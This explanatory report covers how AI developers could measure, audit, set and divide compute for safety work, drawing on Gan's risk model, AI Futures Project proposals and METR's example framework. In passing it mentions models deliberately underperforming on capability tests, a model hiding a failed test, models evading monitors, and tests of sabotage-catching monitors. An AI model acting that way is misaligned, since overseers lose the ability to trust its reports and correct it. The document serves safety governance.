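Auditors with full access to the log could catch most of the tricks in the table above and assess work that has to stay secret, such as tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. They could also estimate how much safety work improves capabilities, rather than count each job as entirely safety or entirely capabilities.

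Auditors are most likely to miss a well-disguised project. The company's researchers will know more than the auditors about what a result is good for, and the value of an insight may become clear only a year later. Auditors may also be reluctant to offend a company that can end their access. The labour isn't very expensive, since one person can check the 100 sampled jobs in ten weeks if each takes half a day. But that person has to be able to read frontier research code, and people with that skill can usually earn more writing such code than auditing it.

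The company also has to give outsiders access. The evaluators that Anthropic plans to host would have access to data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have, but the public couldn't see that data and would have to trust the evaluators. Some of Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment were hard to describe without revealing what the company wanted to keep secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

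This problem should be milder for an audit of safety compute. An auditor could report that the true share was between 4.3 and 5.3 percent, and that a fifth of the sampled jobs were mislabelled, without revealing how any of the jobs worked.

### Publishing the work

The AI Futures Project prefers its publication rule, under which the developer would pay in full for the 3 relabelled units in the table and its competitors would benefit from them. A company could also meet a required safety minimum by donating compute to independent safety organisations, and an auditor could confirm the donation without classifying any work.

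Publication brings in far more reviewers than any auditor could hire. Other researchers might notice that a company claimed a huge amount of compute for a trivial experiment, even though a classifier could pass that experiment as genuine safety research. But publication would not deter a company from counting capability work as safety work if the findings are useful only when combined with methods it keeps secret. The rule also needs a deadline for publishing, because competitors gain little from a capability result that is a year old.

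It would also still need auditors. In the AI Futures Project's version, they have full access to the records of the safety work, and when they grant exceptions they must ensure that any progress on capabilities is still disclosed. This is a narrower job than classifying every project, though deciding what counts as progress on capabilities requires some of the same judgment.

Requiring publication mainly burdens the research itself. Researchers might avoid the newest models, and some findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much publication to require and calls having auditors classify the research a competitive alternative.

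Publication also suits some lines of the accounts much better than others. The hypothetical developer could publish most of its 3.6 units of safety research. But publishing its 8 units of safety training would show competitors how it builds its products, and the records behind its monitoring would contain customers' conversations. So it would make sense to rely on publication for the safety research and have auditors check the other 11 units and the research total of 60 in confidence.

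## Setting the amounts

The hypothetical developer used 3.6 of its 100 units of compute for safety research. Under the main proposals, it would use between 5 and 25. Some proposals fix the share, and others would raise it once models become more capable or more dangerous. A government could also decide how much risk it will accept and work out how much safety research that requires.

### Fixed shares

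Gan cites a 2024 article in *Science*, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the hypothetical developer's research compute would be 20 units. The developer is probably closer to that than its safety research alone suggests, because "ethical use" covers more than safety research. If safety training and evaluations count, it already uses 12.6 units. A third is easy to remember and to compare between companies, but it isn't adjusted for how much useful safety research each company could do.

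The AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70 percent of all compute go to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. These figures are examples from a set of tentative proposals that the group put together in about a week.

It argues for a large safety share because some safety research needs a lot of compute, whether for experiments or for monitoring models as they run. The customer minimum is meant to slow capability research while letting companies keep earning money. Without it, the hypothetical developer could take all the extra safety compute from its customers and continue capability research as before. A 70 percent minimum would be a drastic change for a company like Anthropic, where at most 27 percent of compute spending goes to serving paying customers. Free users would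 presumably count towards the minimum too.

The group expects some of the published safety research to help with capabilities, and assumes that it helps as much as another 5 percent of compute would. That matters a good deal when capability research has only 5 percent. If the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute slows it to 32 percent of its former pace, or to 45 percent with the help from safety research.

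### Shares that change with the danger

The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum near 5 percent and raise it to about 25 percent once the rule seemed to be producing safety progress without much capability progress.

The group also wants the government to adjust both minimums according to models' capabilities, perhaps as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A company could try to avoid stricter minimums by making its models do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by training the models further on AI research tasks to see what they can do.

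Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose thresholds rather than a percentage. They would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or research that makes models safer or society more resilient. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would write guidelines on dividing resources between capability research and safety techniques, and on keeping the companies commercially viable in the meantime.

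They illustrate the thresholds with examples such as an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or a series of incidents in which misaligned models cause a certain amount of harm. They don't think the automation of AI research justifies a reallocation yet. Under their approach, people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on what to do if it improves very fast. Having a plan ready might also prevent a panicked response, such as a ban on data centres.

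The drawback of waiting for a threshold is that safety research takes time. A company that starts hiring safety researchers after a model has broken the encryption will get their results too late for that model. How much this matters depends on how quickly safety research produces useful results and how long the knowledge stays useful. Gan's model quantifies both.

### How Gan's model works

Gan models one developer during the 18 months between an AI that can fully automate coding and an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A regulator wants to make a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, as unlikely as possible without taking too much from customers. The model has six parts:

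1. The shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i) still add up to 1, and start at 50, 5 and 45 percent. Total compute, K, doubles every six months.
2. Capability, F, climbs from 0 to 1 at a pace of φ(F) × √(xK). The multiplier φ grows tenfold along the way because better models do research faster. If the developer halves its research share, it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18.
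3. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which grows each month by 0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/0.05)). Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, for example what the company learns from studying its released models. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth.
4. The danger at any moment is [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S). Here h is the danger of having a model that capable around for a month, and k is the danger of training a more capable one. Knowledge shrinks both. With a 5 percent safety share it halves the danger about every eight months, and with 14.8 percent about every six.
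5. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At the starting shares H is 1.39, which makes the chance 75 percent.
6. The value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute behind them. In the main example, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over the 18 months.

If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, capability research stays at 50 percent and the customers' share, i, can fall to 35.2 percent, where √(i/0.45) is 0.885. Safety gets the remaining 14.8 percent. H falls to 0.86, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

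A looser cap buys more safety. Capability research keeps 50 percent in every row of this table.

| Cap on lost services | Customers | Safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31.2% |

The first ten points of extra safety compute lower the chance by about 17 points, and the last fifteen lower it by about 10.

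The 14.8 percent follows entirely from the cap, which Gan chose, and doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of a catastrophe starts at 5 percent, the same cap gives the same safety share and lowers the chance to 3.1 percent. So quoting 14.8 percent as the right amount of compute for safety would be a mistake.

### Spending early

The developer can do better under the same cap by changing its shares over time. The best twelve-stage plan that Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and cuts that share at every stage until it reaches 5 percent, when models are halfway up the capability scale. This lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 51.0 percent. A two-stage plan does nearly as well, lowering the chance to 52.1 percent. It gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until models are 30 percent of the way up the scale, and 5 percent after that.

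Early safety research takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. It is also more useful, because its findings reduce all the danger still to come.

But "early" here refers to capability rather than time. Research speeds up so much that, by the model's formulas, the first 30 percent of the capability gain takes about 12 of the 18 months. The two-stage plan therefore keeps safety's share at 25.8 percent for two-thirds of the period, then abruptly cuts the safety team's chips by four-fifths. This is sensible only if the danger ends once the 18 months are over, as the main version of the model assumes.

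The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants the extra time to come late, when better models could help with safety research. In Gan's model, safety's share can rise relative to the customers' share only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the 18 months. His main example makes the strange assumption that better models make capability research ten times faster but safety research no faster. If AI systems helped safety researchers even half as much as they helped capability researchers, the case for spending early would be much weaker.

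A company could still follow both pieces of advice at first by sharply raising its safety share when AI starts to automate coding. It could decide later whether to reduce that share, based on how much the models were helping its safety team.

### Who should give up the compute

So far, all the extra safety compute has come from customers. Taking it from capability research instead delays more capable models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before they arrive. Gan finds that, starting from the 14.8 percent allocation, a percentage point taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers.

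The disadvantage of taking compute from research is that it delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Customers wait longer for the finished model and for the chips that capability research will no longer need. If customers could use all those chips, taking compute from research would remove 0.062 of H for each unit of services lost, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers, so customers should give up the compute. If they could use none of the chips, the figure for research would be 0.111, and research should give up compute too.

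The answer also depends on research's starting share of compute. If that share is 65 percent instead of 50, one percentage point is a smaller part of research's total, and losing it causes a delay of only 0.09 months. Once the share exceeds about 64 percent, taking compute from research does less harm than the alternative, even if customers could use every chip this frees.

Anthropic may have crossed that line. Gan calculates from the company's share-offering prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62 percent and 73 percent for everything else. If everything else were capability research, extra safety compute should have come from the customers' share in 2025 and should come from research now.

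But everything else includes free users, employees' own use of Claude and some safety work, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. The figures are also in dollars, not chips. Tom's Hardware's estimate of at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use is too close to 64 percent to settle the matter. Other companies' figures vary just as much. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

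It is also uncertain how quickly customers' benefits level off as they get more compute. If the value of their services rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, research's share should shrink in both cases. If it rises with the three-quarter power, customers' share should shrink in both. Gan describes this as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

Under Gan's main assumptions, if the cap is tight, it makes little difference whether the developer cuts only customers' compute or research compute as well. With a cap of 11.5 percent, cutting both lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.9 points more than the best plan that cuts only customers' compute. With a cap of 69.1 percent, the difference is 9 to 16 points, because customers have so little compute left that taking more from them sacrifices a lot of value. The choice matters much more when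 slowing research sacrifices little value. If customers can't use the chips that research frees, cutting both under the 11.5 percent cap lowers the chance by a further 8.5 points when research starts with 65 percent of compute, and by a further 13.1 points when the value of services rises with the fourth root of compute. A company that puts about two-thirds of its compute into research should therefore consider whose compute to cut as carefully as when to spend it on safety.

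### When safety work speeds up capabilities

Capability spillover changes how much safety compute the regulator can require. Gan tests a version of the model in which each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of compute used for capability research. In that version, research runs roughly 2 percent faster with about 14.5 percent of compute in safety than it would at the starting shares.

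In the model, the spillover is a reason to do more safety research rather than less. It raises the chance of a catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But customers also get better models sooner, so they lose less than the cap allows, and the regulator could require more safety compute until their losses reach the cap. A regulator who fixed the share without knowing about the spillover would leave the chance of a catastrophe 5.4 percentage points higher than necessary.

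By contrast, if there is no spillover, uncertainty about the productivity of safety research causes only a small loss. With constant shares, Gan puts this loss at no more than 0.3 points under his main assumptions and about 1.1 points across twelve variations of them. So before a company fixes its safety share for several years, learning how much its safety work helps capabilities is more important than learning exactly how productive that work is.

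That conclusion depends on measuring the downside in lost services. A government that mainly wanted to slow capability research would view a safety requirement that sped it up less favorably.

### How much the model can prove

The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all the output. His numerical tests are thorough and show that he solved the model correctly, but they don't show whether the model describes the world.

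The level of danger, in particular, is an assumption. Both the 75 percent figure and the idea that extra safety measures could reduce it to 40 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve this reduction, and calculates from that how productive safety research must be.

The results are very sensitive to this number. The next table assumes the same underlying dangers and a constant 14.5 percent of compute for safety.

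| Productivity of safety research | Chance with 5% for safety | Chance with 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, nearly tripling its compute achieves almost nothing. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The model's comparisons, such as between early and late spending, are more useful than its probabilities.

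### What society should be willing to pay

A government using a model like this would still have to choose the cap, which means deciding how much people should give up to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method that US agencies use to value road safety and clean air. The agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

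Avoiding the whole risk would be worth that much, but spending may reduce it only a little. If z is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, the best amount satisfies

z / (1 − z) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests that a plausible value is at least 0.01. He assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction and values a person's remaining life at about 180 times their yearly consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

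This is a rough lower estimate. In the full model, the risk arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Across a wide range of assumptions, Jones found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in most cases, even if people cared nothing about future generations.

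With the same assumptions but a risk of 0.2 percent, the equation gives a right amount of zero, because even the first dollar does too little good to justify spending it. Someone who thinks the risk is small and safety research is ineffective can therefore accept the method and still reject the conclusion.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an even higher figure. It estimates that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year, forever, even on the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing such fears. But this is the most that society should be willing to pay to remove the risk completely, and research that might not work is worth much less. So the estimate alone isn't enough to support the paper's claim that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

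None of this translates directly into a share of a developer's compute. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about sixteen times Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If Jones is even roughly right, the amount society should be willing to pay is unlikely to limit a single company's safety research. The limit is more likely to be the supply of good projects and people to run them, or the company's unwillingness to pay for benefits that mostly go to others.

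His reasoning also suggests that anyone who believes there is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe should accept a loss of AI services much larger than the 11.5 percent cap. In Gan's model, that would mean a safety share of 30 percent or more.

### Working back from a risk target

A government could choose a level of risk instead of a cap. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent a month per company as an example. It supposes that strict safety requirements could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the US. Spread over three companies and 18 months, that 40 percent comes to about 1 percent a month for each company.

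The target is therefore the lowest risk the group thinks the US could achieve on its own, rather than a risk anyone would call acceptable. The group compares it with the US limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group would tighten the target if China adopted similar rules.

To turn a target into an amount of compute, you have to know how much each amount reduces the risk. In Gan's model, a developer that took the compute from customers and kept its shares constant would need to use slightly more than 31 percent of its compute for safety to meet a target of 40 percent. If safety research is half as productive as the model's baseline assumes, a developer could use the same share and miss the target by a long way.

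This makes a risk target a poor way to set next year's safety share, but it is better for deciding later whether to change that share. If assessors think the risk is still above the target after six months, the company has to do more, which could mean more compute for safety, a safer design or a slower release.

### Dividing the budget among risks

After choosing a total, a company has to divide it. The standard rule in economics is to give each unit to the use that would gain the most from it, until the last unit given to each use adds about the same benefit. Gan uses this rule to divide compute among research, safety and customers, and it applies equally well within a safety budget.

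Suppose a company has six units of safety compute and is worried about three equally bad catastrophes. The table shows how much each additional unit devoted to preventing a catastrophe would lower its yearly chance, in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Unit | Loss of control | Biological weapon | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 1 |
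| Fourth | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The six best entries are 10, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 4. The company should therefore spend three units on loss of control, two on biological weapons and one on theft, for a total reduction of 36. Spending two units on each would achieve only 33. One way to check the answer is to move the second biological weapons unit to loss of control, which would give up a reduction of 4 and gain 3.

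The company should allocate compute by how much the next unit would help, not by how large each risk is. If theft were the most likely of the three catastrophes but more compute did nothing to prevent it, the company should allocate no compute to preventing theft. Preventing it might still require guards and better locks, so it makes sense to do the same exercise for staff and money. If the catastrophes aren't equally bad, the company should multiply each entry by the harm that catastrophe would cause. If one project reduces several risks, the company should add its benefits together.

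### When nobody can fill in the table

The calculation is simple, but most of the values it needs are missing. Gan notes that testing his model would require measuring how quickly particular kinds of safety work reduce the assessed danger. Counting papers or test scores wouldn't be enough.

Misuse filters come closest to having usable data on their benefits. A company can run a small filter and a large one on the same thousand dangerous requests and count how many get through each. It still has to guess how many real attackers there are and what they would do with the answers. There is no comparable test for research on controlling models that don't exist yet. A company that relied on measured benefits would therefore spend too much on filters and too little on that research.

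Small errors in the estimates can also cause larger errors in the split. Suppose the benefit of allocating c units to a risk is a × √c, where a measures how effective the work is. The best split then gives each risk an amount proportional to its a², so doubling the estimate of a for one risk quadruples the amount it should get relative to the others.

The consequences of a wrong split are less severe. Say a company has 100 units to divide between loss of control and biological weapons. It knows that *a* is 1 for biological weapons but can't tell whether *a* is 1 or 3 for loss of control.

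| Loss of control / biological weapons | Benefit lost if a is 1 | Benefit lost if a is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0% | 11% |
| 75 / 25 | 3% | 2% |
| 90 / 10 | 11% | 0% |

A 75/25 split is never the best choice, but it loses no more than about 3 percent of the possible benefit either way. A company that can't estimate its returns should therefore give some effort or compute to every serious risk and avoid extreme splits. It should also write down the guesses behind the split, so that reviewers can point to any they disagree with.

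This reassuring result depends on the first units of compute being the most useful. Some projects achieve nothing until they have enough chips to train a large model, so a compromise could leave two such projects with too few to be useful. Before dividing the budget, the company should ask each team for the minimum compute it needs to do useful work.

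## Writing the plan

Once a company has decided how much staff, money and compute each kind of safety work will get, it has to write the decision down so that someone else can check it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a useful starting point. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary frontier developer and based it mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a measure on resources. METR doesn't recommend the text as it stands or claim it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

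The example is far more specific about information and testing time than about compute. It lists more than a dozen things a developer should tell the teams that test its models, including whether anyone spent at least a week of full-time work drawing out the model's abilities. Its commitment on compute is to give those teams "adequate compute budgets" and a scale "appropriate to the evaluation requirements". When METR revised the example in November 2025, it added a default of at least 20 business days for testing but left the wording on compute unchanged. The passage on allocating resources across the company lists "Computational resources" with no further detail.

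An allocation plan has to include the missing amounts. The table lists the plan's contents in the order a company would draft them. The wording is invented, and the amounts are for the hypothetical developer that used 100 units of compute last year.

| Part | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and period | "This plan covers our safety efforts going forward." | "This plan covers all chips we own or rent and all technical staff, from 1 January to 31 December 2027." |
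| Risks and evidence | "We take catastrophic risks seriously." | "We rank loss of control first, because our newest model hid a failed test in 3 of 200 trials." |
| Amounts and base | "We will greatly increase safety compute." | "In the fourth quarter, safety research gets 2 units or 8 percent of all compute, whichever is larger." |
| Staff and skills | "We will hire outstanding safety talent." | "By 30 June we will have the equivalent of 58 full-time safety staff, including 20 who have run large training jobs." |
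| Purposes and milestones | "We will advance the science of alignment." | "By 30 June we will test whether our monitor catches sabotage planted in our own code." |
| Control of chips | "Safety teams will have appropriate access." | "No safety job that fits within the team's share waits more than 48 hours." |
| Incident reserve | "We will respond with suitable resources." | "The chief risk officer can take up to 10 percent of our chips within four hours." |
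| Taking resources back | "Amounts may change with business needs." | "Only the chief executive can cut an amount by more than a tenth, after telling the board." |
| Reporting | "We will share updates where appropriate." | "We will publish planned and actual amounts within 30 days of each quarter's end." |

### Scope, period and risks

The plan has to cover rented chips, subsidiaries and contractors as well as the company's own chips. Otherwise the company could inflate safety's share by moving capability research to whatever the plan leaves out.

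A one-year plan with separate amounts for each quarter should suit most developers. Hiring a researcher can take months, so a plan for a single quarter might end before new staff arrived. During a three-year plan, a developer's compute could grow so much that the original amounts became trivial.

The period the plan covers should also fit the developer's own forecasts. For each risk, the developer in METR's example gives an early, a middle and a late estimate of when its models will pass the highest danger level they have reached so far. If it forecasts a 10 percent chance of passing that level by August, the plan should allocate resources to the extra protections before August.

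The example always includes four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An allocation plan also needs to rank its risks, because a company that only lists them could spend everything on the easiest one. The evidence for the ranking will often be thin, perhaps one test result or a near miss. Even so, it is more useful to a reviewer than a statement that the company takes risks seriously, because the reviewer can ask how the company ran its tests.

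### Amounts

A developer can promise its safety team a fixed amount of compute, which protects the team if the company's total shrinks, or a share of the total, which protects it if the total grows. Suppose the developer expects to use 25 units in the fourth quarter and promises 2 of them to safety research. If the total turns out to be 50, the team will get only 4 percent of it. If the developer instead promises 8 percent and the total turns out to be 20, the team will get only 1.6 units. Promising the larger of the fixed amount and the share covers both cases, though other teams then bear the whole loss when compute falls.

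The commitment "We will raise safety research from 3.6 to 8 units over the year" has at least two meanings. The company might use 8 units during the year, or it might work up to 2 units a quarter by the end, which is a yearly rate of 8. Under the second reading, steady increases would give about 6.5 units for the year. A company could even meet it by changing nothing until December and then raising the rate for the final week. Giving an amount for every quarter rules this out.

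A developer can work out how much to allocate to evaluations from the number of assessments it expects to run. METR's example calls for a light assessment every time a model's effective compute doubles, after each stage of later training and before new teams get access. It also calls for a full assessment before release and, for the most capable models on the market, at least every six months. Suppose a developer allocates 1 unit a year to evaluations, and a full assessment takes 0.2 units and a light one 0.02. Four full and ten light assessments would use the whole allocation. If the developer plans to release six models that year, the allocation is too small, because the full assessments before release would take 1.2 units.

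The plan should also specify which use will lose compute. Otherwise every team can support the increase in safety research and assume that the compute will come from another team.

### Staff and milestones

If safety compute more than doubles and the team stays the same size, each researcher has to find good uses for more than twice as much compute, so new staff should start slightly before the compute becomes available. The team also needs engineers who can keep a large job running. METR's example includes engineering support for evaluation teams, to set up tests and find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

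Its standard for skills is easy to meet. Each evaluation team must include members with a relevant research background, experience designing established tests, or three years of applied work in a related field. Two such people on a team of twenty would be enough. An allocation plan can avoid this weakness by specifying how many people must have each skill.

Because research may fail, a milestone should be work that the company can finish whatever the result. For example, a company could commit to planting 100 acts of sabotage in its code and reporting how many its monitor catches. A result of only 12 would still be worth knowing. "We will solve sabotage by June" is a bad milestone because the company can't be sure the research will succeed.

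Numerical targets suit more mature work, such as filters that a company already runs. METR's template for developers behind the frontier suggests publishing targets for measures such as how well safeguards resist attack and how quickly the company responds to a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Such targets could harm exploratory research, since a team that has to reach one will be tempted to choose an easy test.

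### Who controls the chips

A safety team can have a generous budget and still spend most of the year waiting for chips. In a large shared computing system, researchers usually submit their jobs to a scheduler, software that orders the jobs by priority and starts each one when enough chips are free. Whoever sets the priorities at the company can deprive a team of chips without changing its budget.

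Suppose a developer has 100,000 equally fast chips and has promised safety research 4.8 percent of them for the quarter, an average of 4,800. A large training run has priority for the first ten weeks, and no safety job starts. The safety team would then need 20,800 chips at once to use its full allocation in the remaining three weeks. It probably won't have enough good experiments ready. If it runs poor ones just to use up the allocation, the developer's accounts will still show that it kept its promise.

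Waits of a few days also slow research down, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. A team whose experiments take two days can complete about 45 rounds in a quarter if each experiment starts immediately, but only 13 if each first waits five days in the queue. The team can still use all its chips by running three or four times as many experiments at once, but simultaneous experiments can't build on each other's results.

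A plan can deal with most of this in a few rules:

- Safety research has first call on its share of the chips. Other teams can borrow idle ones, but their jobs stop when a safety job needs them.
- A safety job that fits within the share starts within a set time, such as 48 hours.
- The share includes the newest chips in the same proportion as the company's whole supply.
- The head of safety research decides which safety jobs run first.

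Teams that borrow chips have to save their progress often, because they may lose the chips at short notice. It is harder to plan for a training run that needs nearly every chip for a month. The plan should specify in advance whether safety research ever has to give up its chips for such a run, for how long, and how the company will make up the lost chip time.

These rules are easy to check. A scheduler can record when each job joined the queue and when it started, so an auditor can calculate the longest wait.

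METR's example barely covers scheduling, but it lists the capacity to run tests in parallel as a separate item from the compute budget, and tests before a launch need that capacity. It also calls for outside experts to ask, at least every quarter, how hard it would be for a few people in the company to "divert a large fraction of compute" to a project of their own. The question is about a small group gaining control of powerful AI, but answering it would also show who could take chips from a safety team.

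AI agents could make the queue longer, since thousands of them can submit jobs day and night. METR's example mentions requiring approval before models allocate compute as one way to oversee them inside a company. The plan should protect a safety team's share of compute from AI agents as well as from other researchers.

### A reserve for incidents

A company can't plan when it will need chips to respond to an incident. If a model has been hiding its behaviour from its monitors, the company may want to search months of the model's past work and rerun old tests within days. In METR's example, the company promises resources "appropriate for the severity of the serious incident" without giving an amount, but it does have deadlines for a first report. It has two days to report serious damage to critical infrastructure, five to report a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and 15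 to report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises the risk.

With deadlines like these, how quickly the company can get chips matters more than the yearly amount. For a developer with 100,000 chips, a reserve of 1 unit equals 1,000 chips running all year. An investigation that needs 10,000 chips for a week would take ten weeks on those 1,000, even though it would use only about a fifth of the unit. The reserve is therefore better written as a right to take up to 10,000 chips at short notice, with a limit of 1 unit over the year. Other teams can use the chips until an incident occurs, so none have to stand idle.

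The plan should also name the people who will investigate an incident and the work they can drop to do it. In some incidents chips will be plentiful, because the company should first stop the dangerous training run, which frees the chips it was using.

### Taking resources back

No company will deliver exactly the planned amount. Data centres fail, and experiments sometimes finish early. If the plan allowed no shortfall, a team with nothing useful to run in the last week of a quarter would have a reason to waste compute.

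A permitted shortfall of 10 percent a quarter solves this, but a company could then fall 10 percent short every quarter. So it should have to make up each shortfall in the following quarter. If safety research should get 2 units in the fourth quarter, at most 0.2 units can then be missing at the end of the year, and the next plan can begin by making up that amount.

Larger cuts need a decision by someone who doesn't gain from them. METR's example makes the head of research or product responsible for managing risks, but that person would benefit from extra chips for capability research. It also includes a chief risk officer who can't be in charge of research or products, and a board-level committee that meets at least quarterly and can take concerns to the board without going through the chief executive. It would be sensible for the chief executive to decide on larger cuts after hearing from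 the chief risk officer and telling the committee.

A log of exceptions should record the size and cause of every shortfall and who decided on it. It should distinguish between chips that a team didn't request and chips that it requested but didn't get. The first kind of shortfall suggests that the team is too small or short of ideas. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly experienced the second kind. A board that saw ten such entries in a quarter would learn of the problem long before anyone resigned.

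### What to publish

The public needs enough information to see whether the company did what it promised, and a regulator needs enough to check that the published figures are accurate, but neither needs to see the code.

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Published | Planned and actual safety amounts; their shares of research and total compute; definitions; number and size of exceptions |
| Regulator only | Compute for every use, by quarter; number of chips; waiting times; ranking of risks with test results; full log of exceptions |
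| Internal | Experiment designs and code; plans for unreleased models; details of gaps in monitoring; individual staff records |

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) suggest that companies publicly disclose how much they spend on compute each quarter for pre-training, mid-training and post-training (successive stages of building a model), safety work, and inference (running the model). Investors could then see how a company balances safety against speed, and insurers and large customers could use standard disclosures to judge its risks.

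The proposal is simple and would give outsiders much more information than they have now. Its main weakness is that it doesn't define "safety work". Tomei and colleagues describe post-training as including some safety work, such as attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so the same job could fit under two headings. The hypothetical developer could report anything from 3.6 to 14.6 units for last year. Tomei and colleagues warn that inconsistent measures have let investment funds exaggerate their environmental credentials, and they want standard disclosures to prevent "safety washing" in AI, which would first require a common definition of safety work.

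Quarterly figures could also reveal a company's plans. If its spending on pre-training tripled in the spring, competitors would have reason to expect a new model. Tomei and colleagues respond to concerns about secrecy by pointing to drug companies, which disclose research spending, trial methods and timetables without revealing their formulas. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because patents protect a drug even after its formula is known, while an AI developer often has only secrecy to protect its training methods. To reveal less, a company could publish one figure for all research and training and give the regulator the figures for each stage.

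METR's example includes a quarterly report to regulators on risks from models that the company uses internally. The report can include the fraction of compute that goes to projects kept secret within the company and the fraction used by its AI assistants and AI researchers. The suggested figures don't include the share that goes to safety, but a company that has calculated the others could easily add it.

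Some details are too sensitive to publish, but a regulator can inspect them at the company without taking copies. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks in 2026 attacking parts of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A published plan that listed every activity with little or no monitoring would save an attacker much of that work.

METR's example has a good rule for redactions a company makes before publication. The company describes what kind of material it removed and why, keeps the full text for five years, and shows that text to an independent expert, who comments on whether the redactions were justified.

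Staff should see more of the plan than the public does. They are the most likely to notice that promised chips haven't arrived, but only if they know what the company promised. METR's example lets employees comment anonymously on the outside experts' quarterly report, and the same arrangement would work well for the quarterly figures in an allocation plan.

### A one-page plan

The hypothetical developer now wants to raise its safety research compute from 3.6 units a year to a yearly rate of 8 units within four quarters. For simplicity, its total compute stays at 100 units a year, or 25 units a quarter.

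| Use | Owner | Average quarter, 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Head of safety research | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 6.5 |
| Evaluations | Head of testing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Safety training | Head of model training | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8 |
| Monitoring | Head of security | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
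| Incident reserve | Chief risk officer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Capability research and training | Head of research | 11.85 | 11.30 | 11.00 | 10.70 | 10.50 | 43.5 |
| Serving customers | Head of product | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 38 |

The rest of the plan fits in a second table.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Scope and period | All owned and rented chips and all technical staff, January to December 2027 |
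| Unit | 1 percent of the processing capacity used in 2026, with chips weighted by speed |
| Growth | If total compute exceeds 25 units in a quarter, every safety amount rises in proportion; if it falls, the amounts stay the same |
| Source | Capability research gives up 3.9 units: 2.9 to safety research and 1 to the reserve |
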